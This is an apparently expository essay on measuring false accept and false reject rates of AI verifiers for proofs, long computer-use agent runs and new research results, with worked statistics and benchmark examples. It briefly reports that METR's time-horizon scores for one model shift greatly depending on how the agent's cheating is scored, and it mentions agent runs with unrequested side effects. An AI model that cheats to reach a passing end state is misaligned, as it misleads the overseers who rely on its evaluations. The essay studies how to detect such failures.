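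They also tested graders on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Privileged information raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, and that of the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%, nearly matching the stronger model's unaided score. This result is less relevant to reference solutions because the privileged information consisted of marking guidelines. They derived some of these guidelines from 20 rated answers in each part of the benchmark, then applied them to the whole part, including those 20 answers, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

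A grader with a reference solution still needs anchoring. It may reject a valid solution that uses a different method, or accept a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer. In a separate test on questions about images, privileged information did not reduce the grader's preference for its own answers. The reference can also be wrong, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed.

A specialist may need days to write a solution to one hard problem, but the developer can reuse it for every later system until it leaks into training data. Using problems whose authors have not published their solutions reduces that risk. Software can greatly reduce the expert work needed to produce reference answers. Li and colleagues obtained correct outputs by running existing scientific programs on new inputs. Hiding those inputs was important because one agent's program passed all six public examples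 but crashed on a hidden input containing an unfamiliar category.

The reference solution can also serve as a test item, since a good verifier should accept it. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes verifiers for command-line tasks. On 33 tasks, its verifiers rejected 97% of empty submissions and 89% of cut or corrupted reference solutions, but accepted only 45% of the intact ones. Their main weakness was rejecting correct solutions, which a test with only wrong items would have missed.

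The errors in these items are similar to those in the target population, but the problems are different. Somebody has already solved every problem with a reference answer, and the verifier may do worse on problems nobody has solved.

### Machine-checked results

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a formal proof follows from stated axioms. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core program checks every step. If the core program accepts a complete proof with no extra assumptions, an error in the reasoning is very unlikely, however long or unfamiliar the argument is.

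The difficulty is in translating the result into formal language, which may require definitions that nobody has formalised yet. A successful check shows that the formal statement is true, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether it is true or false, so these labels measure only the verifier's false reject rate. To measure false accepts, the developer needs statements that somebody has formally disproved, for example with a checked counterexample.

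The proof assistant Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. Ordinary notation can mislead too. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who forgets this can prove a statement that looks like the intended theorem but means something else.

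An expert therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim. This is much less work than checking a forty-page proof, and experts who can't follow the proof may still be able to do it. The developer can also ask for a formal example that satisfies all the assumptions, which shows that they don't contradict each other. Another check is whether known special cases follow from the theorem. The developer can measure how often experts miss a mismatch by planting altered formal statements among the real ones.

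Even when the formal statement is faithful, a formal proof only shows that the conclusion is true. The written proof that the verifier judged may still contain a gap that the formal proof filled in. In physics, the formal proof also doesn't show whether the assumptions describe the experiment. Formalised results probably come more often from fields where formal definitions already exist, so the verifier's error rate on them may not hold elsewhere.

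Simpler programs have the same limitation. FinVerBench tested a rule-based checker that never raised a false alarm on a sound financial statement. It still missed 47% of the planted errors at its strictest setting, because those errors broke relationships outside the 15 it checked.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some outputs can be labeled reliably months or years later, when a laboratory tests a prediction or an author withdraws a paper. Retractions for fatal errors identify only incorrect outputs, so they measure a verifier's false accept rate, while successful replications help to measure its false reject rate.

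To find papers with known errors, *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Many authors had not said what the error was, and keeping only preprints with clearer withdrawal comments left 2,190. Manual review then removed more, including those whose error a reader could not have found in the manuscript, such as a bug in unpublished code. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that a withdrawn preprint may contain errors besides the stated one, so a verifier's objection that doesn't match the withdrawal comment could still be correct.

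The test also needs sound papers for comparison. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for nearly every one. A verifier like this would flag almost all retracted papers but also almost all sound ones, so its J would be close to zero.

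Retractions over-represent errors that somebody could find and had a reason to look for. A verifier may also know about a retraction from its training data, so the developer should use outcomes from after the verifier's training ended, or record its verdicts before the outcomes are known. Measured error rates go out of date while the developer waits for outcomes, because a verifier's errors shift as the system under training improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, also found this shift.

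Experiments should include some outputs that the verifier rejected. Suppose it accepts 300 of 500 proposed reaction mechanisms, and a laboratory can test 50 of them. If the laboratory tests only accepted mechanisms, the developer learns what share of those are wrong but can't calculate either error rate. Suppose instead that it tests a random 30 of the accepted mechanisms and a random 20 of the rejected ones:

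| | Tested | Confirmed | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Rejected by the verifier | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Each tested mechanism represents ten in the full set, so an estimated 300 mechanisms are wrong. The verifier accepted 120 of them, for a false accept rate of 40%. It rejected 20 of the 200 correct ones, for a false reject rate of 10%. The false reject rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two confirmed mechanisms. Both rates also assume that the experiments gave the right answer, but a contaminated sample could have made a correct mechanism look wrong.

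## Anchoring verifiers of long agent runs

An agent that edits a spreadsheet or books a flight often leaves a record of hundreds of screenshots and actions, and only a few of them may show whether the run succeeded. A forty-page derivation is also long, but a reader can at least find the whole argument in it.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verifiers of computer use, includes a 115-step recording in which a person was asked to make a logo with a triangle. The person drew a pentagon instead, then recoloured and exported the logo as instructed. A reviewer will miss the error unless they compare the shape with the instruction.

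A verifier can also miss a side effect when the task was completed. In another recording, somebody did the requested project-management work but posted the update to an organisation-wide channel, which the instruction hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

If only one of 300 screenshots shows the error, a reviewer who has time to open just 30 at random has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Reading the last 30 instead works well for checking the final result but is unlikely to reveal a message sent halfway through.

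### End state and process

An end-state label records whether the user got what they asked for without unwanted changes, while a process label records whether the agent acted well along the way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, which reports both. It judges the end state by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process by a scored list of criteria.

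The process and end-state labels differ when something outside the agent's control stops it. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process, even though the user doesn't get the product. On one set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 63.5% of GPT-5's runs on process but 39.9% on end state.

Cheating is the opposite case, because the end state may look right even though the agent reached it unacceptably. METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. A developer therefore has to decide how to label cheating before looking at the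 results.

### Building the trusted set

A program can label many end states by inspecting the files, database records and sent messages that a run leaves behind. It can also list every lasting change the run made, so reviewers can check the list for side effects instead of searching hundreds of screenshots. Reviewers still have to label what the program can't settle, such as whether a written summary answers the question. They should also check a random sample of the program's labels, because its rules may be wrong.

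Long runs are often a small share of the total, so a simple random sample will contain few of them. The developer can group runs by length, sample accepted and rejected runs separately within each group, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

The length of a run is easy to measure, but it partly depends on whether the agent succeeds, since a stuck agent keeps going. Rosset and colleagues examined AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 labelled web runs. Of the 707 runs that exceeded their step budget, 94% failed, compared with 48% of the runs in which the agent stopped by itself. The developer should therefore also group tasks by how long they would take a person, which doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

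Reviewers should start with the same record as the verifier. If they also have the finished files, they may disagree with the verifier only because the screenshots left something out. The developer can give reviewers the files afterwards for a random subsample and count how many labels change.

Reviewers need access to the same full record as the verifier, not just the extracts it selected. In a typical run of 47 screenshots, the Universal Verifier picked out about ten for close analysis. Reviewers who saw only those ten would miss any evidence the verifier had overlooked in the rest, and their labels would make it look more accurate than it is.

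### When pooled agreement hides the longest runs

Suppose an agent has completed 2,000 office tasks, and the developer somehow knows the truth about every run:

| Length of run | Runs | Right | Accepted by verifier | Verdicts correct | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 actions | 1,400 | 980 | 973 | 93.5% | 10% |
| 100 to 300 actions | 500 | 250 | 280 | 86% | 20% |
| Over 300 actions | 100 | 30 | 69 | 55% | 60% |
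| All | 2,000 | 1,260 | 1,322 | 90% | 18% |

The verifier judges 90% of all runs correctly, but it accepts 60% of the wrong runs in the longest band. Of the 69 runs it accepts in that band, 42 are wrong. The acceptance rate does not reveal this problem, because it is about 69% for both the shortest and the longest runs.

In practice, the developer has labels for only some runs. A random sample of 200 would include about ten long runs, seven of them wrong. If the verifier accepted four of those seven, the 95% interval for its false accept rate on long runs would be 18% to 90%.

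Suppose the developer instead spends 60 of the 200 labels on long runs, 40 accepted and 20 rejected. Reviewers find that 24 of the accepted runs and 18 of the rejected ones are wrong. The estimate is then:

wrong and accepted = 69 × 24/40 = 41.4

wrong and rejected = 31 × 18/20 = 27.9

false accept rate = 41.4 / (41.4 + 27.9) = 60%

The 95% interval is now about plus or minus 12 points, if the 100 long runs are treated as a sample of all the long runs this agent might produce. The other 140 labels are enough for a rough estimate in the shorter bands.

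The developer should report both error rates for each length band, with the number of labelled runs behind them. The pooled figure describes only the current mix of run lengths. If the agent takes on longer tasks, the pooled false accept rate will rise even if the verifier gets no worse at any given length.

### Labels given after seeing the verdict

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs with human labels for both end state and process. The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and searches separately for side effects.

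In-house annotators labelled 140 of the runs. Outside annotators labelled the other 106, with two annotators for nearly every run. They first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

The table shows how the end-state results changed. The counts are reconstructed from the published rates.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
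|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, accepted by the verifier | 11 | 11 |
| Runs labelled failures but accepted | 4 | 4 |
| False reject rate | 62% | 35% |
| False accept rate | 5% | 4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. The verifier's verdicts were the same in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from annotators changing their labels. Of the 34 individual judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure, matching the verifier's verdicts.

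Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, but the verifier found a cheaper one in the results. Other annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation. A developer can test for this by showing reviewers invented objections to sound runs and counting how often the reviewers accept them.

The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other depends on the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts. With those labels, the verifier's kappa averaged 0.58 over three runs, and the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. Before the annotators saw the verdicts, their kappa was 0.57 with each other but only 0.39 with the verifier.

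The labels also have limited reliability. The two annotators for each run disagreed on 20% of end states before seeing the verdicts, so annotators were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. That is more than the verifier's measured false accept rate, so the labels can't show whether the true rate is 2% or 10%. The annotators also worked from the verifier's list of criteria, so both could easily have overlooked a requirement missing from that list.

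On the 140 in-house runs, the false accept rate was 1%, but the team had developed the verifier over 32 experiments, measuring its agreement with the labels on those same runs. On the outside runs, the false accept rate averaged 8% over three tries.

The Universal Verifier is probably a large improvement. Two older verifiers accepted 60% and 40% of the failed outside runs, and the annotators' changes of mind can't easily explain such a wide gap between those rates and the Universal Verifier's. The choice of verifier also greatly affects published scores. WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, comes with its own verifier, which passed 74.6% of runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of the same runs on end state.

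Even so, the annotators judged 4 of the 15 runs it accepted in the table to be failures. When most runs fail, a false accept rate of 4% can mean that a quarter of the accepted runs are failures.

### Labels on steps and subgoals

In CUAVerifierBench, annotators disagreed more about process than about end states, with a kappa of 0.45 before they saw the verdicts. Narrower questions may reduce this disagreement. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators answered four questions about every step of 305 agent runs: which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels, and each run took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

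A reviewer labelled every run before seeing the annotator's work. Kappa between the two ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the targeted subgoal. The paper doesn't make clear whether this comparison used the annotators' labels from before or after the reviewer's feedback, and revised labels would overstate the agreement. The team had also removed tasks with unclear goals, which would have been harder to label.

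The table compares the best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with human performance. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100.

| Question about each step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

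The score for each question covers only the steps where the previous answer was correct, so the 94.3 for completion leaves out steps on which the verifier had already gone wrong. A separate measure avoids this problem by scoring judgments of whether each subgoal was complete by the end of the run. The verifier judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for people.

The verifier is therefore much better anchored for end states than for process. It marked about 5% of steps as having an infeasible subgoal, while annotators marked 15%. A developer who used it to explain failures would often blame the agent for an obstacle in its environment. More reasoning didn't help, since the same model scored 67.5 on feasibility with no reasoning.

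Wang and colleagues then used this verifier to score 14 models by the share of tasks in which the model completed every feasible subgoal. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, and the verifier judges 94.1% of subgoals correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge every subgoal correctly in only about 57% of tasks, though the share would be higher if its errors cluster. To anchor the published scores, the team would need to report how often the verifier's verdict on a whole task matches the annotators'.

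Process labels can still reveal problems that end-state checks miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal and would have passed an end-state check, but at one point it spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

### Runs paired with the wrong instruction

A developer can also make failed runs with known labels by changing the instructions. For *AgentHorizon*, annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in a requirement and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Matching each recording with the other instruction turns a successful run into a failure. Planted errors can leave traces in the altered work, but swapping instructions leaves the recording unchanged.

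Lù and colleagues checked this by giving one verifier, Qwen 3.6 27B, the runs without their instructions. It marked 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped runs as successful. The swapped runs therefore looked as complete as the matched ones to this verifier, and it could tell the two apart only by comparing the runs with the instruction.

The next table shows results on the harder part of the benchmark. Some verifiers received the whole record in one request, while others used tools to search it.

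| Verifier | How it read the record | False accept rate | False reject rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 10% | 28% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | One request | 19% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 35% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | One request | 39% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 25% | 23% | 0.52 |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse overall. Measured error rates therefore apply to a specific combination of model and software for reading the record, and a developer who changes either needs to measure them again. The rates also depend on how the team chose the harder runs, which were those that three other models often misjudged.

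The labels behind the false reject rates cover only 523 of the 850 matched runs. Reviewers dropped the other 327 because they couldn't resolve their concerns about them. Those 327 probably included many of the hardest runs to judge, so verifiers may reject good runs more often than the table shows.

Reviewers kept all 850 swapped runs after spending an average of 15 minutes on each. This may mean that the swaps worked every time, or that reviewers expected a mismatch and didn't look hard for exceptions. The team didn't collect independent repeat labels, so nobody can estimate the reviewers' error rate from disagreements between them.

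The swapped runs also represent only one kind of failure. Each is a recording of a person competently carrying out a slightly different request. Real agents also get stuck in loops, crash or gradually lose track of the task, and Lù and colleagues warn that their results don't cover those failures.

### When the program is wrong more often than the model

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that inspect the end state, which can seem like an obvious source of true labels, with a language model on tasks across 65 artificial websites. The programs checked the log of requests that each run had sent to the site's server. The model had the same log, plus screenshots and written criteria.

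They first tested both on constructed cases: 183 successful human runs, the same runs cut off before the last required action, and 183 empty runs. The programs were right in 98.9% of cases and the model in 98.2%. This test favoured the programs, because the team had included only human runs that already passed the task's verifier.

The order reversed on real agent runs. In a human audit of 120 runs, weighted to represent all 3,689, the model was right about 92.2% of outcomes and the programs about 88.9%. The difference is small for a sample of that size, and two human labellers sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.86), so the audit doesn't establish that the model is the better verifier. It does show that developers shouldn't treat the programs' verdicts as true without checking them.

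The audit also suggests that a reviewer who checked only the runs where the model and the programs disagreed would have found fewer than a quarter of the model's mistakes. They disagreed on 6.9% of runs. Combined with the two accuracy figures, this implies that the model was right in about three-quarters of the disagreements and that both were wrong on roughly 6% of all runs. These estimates are rough because they rest on 120 audited runs.

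### Runs that last days

The labelled runs in these studies are long compared with a chatbot's answer, but short compared with a day's work:

| Benchmark | Labelled runs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CUAVerifierBench | 246 | 47 screenshots in a typical run from the team's logs |
| OSWorld-Pro | 305 | 55 steps on average, 149 at most |
| AgentHorizon | 850 recordings | 121 steps for the median item, at least 200 for 83 of the 1,373 items |

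AgentHorizon's recordings average about 12 minutes and total 166 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours of human work, is nearly 60 times as long as the average recording. None of these studies measured a verifier's errors on runs that last days.

Verifiers are already judging runs longer than the labelled ones. When Wang and colleagues scored other models on *OSWorld-Pro*, they allowed up to 250 steps. MiniMax M3 used 201 on average, so many of its runs must have been longer than the longest run with human labels. The verifier needed the whole record in one request, and only the GPT-5.6 models could accept requests that large. A run of several thousand steps would probably require a different method of reading the record, which would have its own error rates.

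Labelling such runs in the same detail would take a very long time. In *OSWorld-Pro*, labelling about 16,800 steps took more than 5,000 hours, or roughly 18 minutes per step. At that rate, a run of 3,000 actions would take about 890 hours. At the pace of AgentHorizon's reviewers, the same run would take about six hours, but they were only confirming a mismatch that the swap was meant to create.

A developer with runs of that length can still use programs to check the final state and list lasting changes, then ask reviewers to label those changes and a random sample of the intermediate stages. This would reveal some false accepts, but reviewers could miss an early mistake that made a later stage pointless. Extrapolating error rates from shorter runs is also risky, because longer runs may fail in new ways. Until reviewers have fully labelled some of the longest runs, the developer should report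 error rates only up to the longest labelled band of run lengths and list longer runs as unmeasured.

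## Anchoring verifiers of new research results

More time may not be enough for a reviewer to verify a new research result, because there is no reference answer to compare it with and only a few specialists can referee it. By contrast, a reviewer with enough time can determine whether an agent run of several days did what the user asked.

A new result need not be difficult. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a topological object that the problem's authors had only just defined. They spent two or three hours trying to prove that it always had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems that later tried the problem also found counterexamples. Experts could check these, but a day before the problem's authors found theirs, nobody knew the right answer to test a verifier against.

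### Correctness, originality and worth

A new result also needs separate judgments on several criteria. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, separates the correctness of a proof from its faithfulness to the intended problem, its originality and its significance.

A correct answer may not be original. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers. The website that listed the problems called a problem open if its owner didn't know of a solution.

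Machine-checked proofs do not prevent this kind of dispute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, all with formal proofs. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Finding the same result in an earlier paper shows that it isn't original, but a label of "original" remains uncertain even when a search finds nothing. Worth is harder to label, because two experts can disagree about it without either being mistaken, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how often they err. A developer should therefore record the three verdicts separately and measure the verifier's errors on each.

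### Refereed solutions to unpublished problems

Correctness labels are most reliable in mathematics, and the First Proof project has collected some of the best for research-level work. In February 2026, its organisers released ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and kept the answers off the internet until a week after the release (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

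The organisers did not grade the first batch. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. These counts come from separate reviews, so they are weak evidence about which system did better.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 referees to grade the 39 anonymised solutions. Two or three referees reported on each solution, giving most weight to correctness. Each referee rated the solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. If they were unsure whether an error was minor, they considered whether they would trust an expert's repair without reviewing it.

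The organisers counted the first two ratings as passes:

| System | Solutions | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 39 | 17 | 3 | 19 |

Technical faults explain ProofCouncil's missing solution and may have lowered Momus's score.

The editors' summaries describe few disagreements between referees, and none about whether a solution should pass. In the hardest case, the referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions. Its central claim was probably true, but proving it would have taken substantial work. The referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people working separately.

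A pass was weak evidence of originality. The organisers told referees to give any correct, comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", no matter how poor its citations were. All three passing solutions to a problem about Möbius bands drew heavily on a published paper by the problem's author without properly crediting it, and one followed the paper line by line in places.

Wrong solutions often had their gap at the hardest step. Referees repeatedly found solutions that worked out the routine parts in detail but justified the crucial claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain it. One solution cited a paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. An expert who can't follow the whole proof can still give a partial label by checking a citation like that.

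The grading meeting lasted two days. If all 30 referees worked throughout, they spent about 1.5 person-days on each solution. Creating the problems is also slow. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in their first report that a typical mathematician might produce and solve only a few suitable questions a year. They scheduled a third batch for August to October 2026, with a process similar to the second batch's.

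Labels like these can expose a verifier's mistakes. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) compared the referees' verdicts with those of its system's critic, which used GPT-5.5 Pro to review each draft. The critic accepted one solution that the referees rejected, and it rejected every draft of another solution that they passed.

The team then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the wrongly accepted solution again. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After receiving the human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after receiving the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. A verifier of a new result won't have a human solution or referees' reports, so a developer should withhold them when measuring its errors.

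### Problems nobody has solved

Every First Proof problem had a short solution that somebody knew. Open problems may have no short solution, and AI systems can solve a much smaller share of them. Liu reports that Aletheia, working autonomously, solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. The count may leave out correct answers that turned out to have been published already. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, proved an Erdős problem that had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

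People who pose open problems can judge the answers even without a solution of their own to compare them with. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 problems from working mathematicians and received reviews for 21 of them. The reviewers rated 5 solutions as complete and 2 as promising but not yet verified. Another 8 made useful progress, 4 had no apparent errors but made little progress, and 2 solved an easier problem than the one posed.

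No reviewer found a claimed solution mathematically false, so the two misread problems were the clearest failures. The critic is unlikely to catch a misreading because it shares the author model's reading of the question. A developer can reduce this risk by having the person who posed the problem confirm the exact statement that the solution proves.

Between 5 and 16 of the 30 solutions (17% to 53%) were complete, depending on how many of the two unverified solutions and the nine that nobody reviewed are complete. The reviewed solutions may also not be typical, since a researcher can dismiss an obvious failure quickly but may need months to confirm a complete proof.

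### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

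Even a formal proof may not settle whether a result has been proved. Liu notes that researchers disputed whether the formal statement of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, matched the informal one. The formal proof was about 230,000 lines long.

Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

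Outside readers have checked only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked 11 OpenAI preprints with their verifier, OSVerify, and found mistakes in every one (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*). Liu, a co-author, says that the preprints came from the October release and that experts confirmed the mistakes, but that the main conclusions survived revision. Whether such a manuscript should be labeled correct depends on whether the developer is judging its conclusion or its proof as written.

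The published figures only loosely limit how many manuscripts could have been wrong. If each manuscript counts as one main result, at least 0.4% were wrong when released, because OpenAI withdrew three. At most 58% were wrong if every formal statement matches the result it formalizes, because the other 42% have formal proofs.

Experts who choose what to read will mostly check results that interest them, so a random sample would narrow the range more reliably. Because errors can spread from one manuscript to those that rely on it, the sample should consist of families of dependent manuscripts, with referees starting from the one the others rely on. If referees found a fatal error in 6 of 60 families, the 95% interval for the share of families with such an error would be about 4% to 21%.

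At First Proof's pace, refereeing one manuscript from each of 60 families would take about 90 person-days. The true figure would probably be higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and its referees could compare up to four solutions to the same problem.

Even this sample could not measure the error rates of OpenAI's selection process, because referees would also need some of the answers that OpenAI chose not to publish. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would at least show how often the model succeeds.

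### When right results are rare

Success rates matter because they affect how likely an accepted result is to be right. The table shows what a verifier would accept from 1,000 results if it accepted 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, whatever their source.

| Share of results that are right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
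| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 44% (as in First Proof's second batch) | 392 | 56 | 87% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier's Youden's J is 0.8 in every row, and its error rates are the same on new research results as on solvable problems. A developer who anchored it on solvable problems would expect about nine in ten acceptances to be right. But if only one new result in twenty is right, two in three acceptances are wrong.

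The share of correct results can also vary between systems on the same problems. In First Proof's second batch, referees passed six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions but only one of Momus's ten. With this verifier, 95% of the results it accepted would be correct at ProofCouncil's rate and 50% at Momus's.

If only 5% of results are right, the false accept rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for 90% of acceptances to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to reject all of about 570 results known to be wrong. First Proof's second batch supplied 22 failed solutions. Rejecting all 22 would show, with the same confidence, only that the false accept rate is no higher than about 13%.

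The acceptance rate gives some warning that right results are rare. In the 5% case, the verifier accepts 14% of results, and the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the 5% exactly:

share right = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%

But a verifier with a false accept rate of 14% would also accept 14% of results if none were correct. So when correct results are rare, a small error in estimating the false accept rate can determine whether the developer appears to have made any discoveries.

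If experts can still referee some of the results, the developer can avoid this problem by having them check a random sample of those the verifier accepted. If about a third of 30 sampled acceptances are right, the 95% interval is about 17 percentage points either way. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out the 90% suggested by an anchor set in which half the results are right, and it doesn't rely on error rates from other problems.

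### Empirical research

Empirical results are harder to label than proofs because a conclusion can be wrong even if every step of the analysis is sound. For example, the sample may have been unusual, or a measure may not have captured what the researchers meant to study.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished AI research and had the original researchers judge the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. These judges were unusually well qualified because they had already studied the questions themselves.

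Two cases can show how an agent fails, but they cannot calibrate a verifier. If a verifier had also rejected both results, its false accept rate could still be as high as 78%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Its false reject rate would be unknown because neither result was right. To estimate a false accept rate of about 30% to within 10 points, a developer would need about 80 wrong results, preferably from many different questions.

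The labels would need checking too. An author may reject a valid approach because it differs from their own, or a correct result because it seems unimportant. The developer can ask for separate verdicts on whether the data support the conclusion and whether the conclusion matters. A second expert can independently answer the first question.

Replication can provide evidence that depends less on an expert's opinion. Rerunning the agent's code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but repeats any bugs. Another team can find these bugs by writing new code from the description of the method. Collecting new data can show whether the original finding was due to chance.

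Replications can be wrong too, and the correction for expert errors also works for them. If replications confirm 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, and 20 of 50 randomly chosen findings replicate, the estimated share of true findings is 47%, rather than the 40% that replicated.

Later outcomes can provide evidence of a result's worth, which a replication can't. If other groups build on a result and their work succeeds, the result was probably useful. But a lack of later work is weak evidence against the result, because researchers may never have read about it.

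### Filtering out wrong results

When correct results are rare, experts who read everything spend most of their time on wrong ones. A developer can use a verifier to discard some of the wrong results and leave experts to judge the rest. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for this purpose, aiming to reject as many wrong results as possible while losing no more than a fixed share of the correct ones.

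If p is the share of results that are right, the number that experts must read for each right one they receive is:

reviews per right result = 1 + [(1 − p) × false accept rate] / (p × sensitivity)

For the verifier in the earlier example, with p at 5%, this is about 3.1, compared with 20 if experts read everything.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them. One model repeatedly splits a solution into smaller parts and looks for errors in each part, with access to the whole solution. A second model receives one suspected error at a time and judges several times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the second model judges any one suspected error to be serious in at least a set share of these repeated judgements.

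Nie and colleagues tested this on First Proof solutions, deliberately using weak models so that the problems would exceed the models' abilities. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. At that threshold, gpt-oss-120b accepted 64% of the wrong solutions when it voted repeatedly on whole solutions. OSVerify accepted 42% with the same model, and further training of the second model reduced this to 38%.

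The next table applies the results for OSVerify without further training to 1,000 new results, 50 of them right.

| Right results lost, at most | False accept rate | Results left for experts | Right results among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0% | 50% | 521 | 50 |
| 5% | 42% | about 447 | 47 or 48 |
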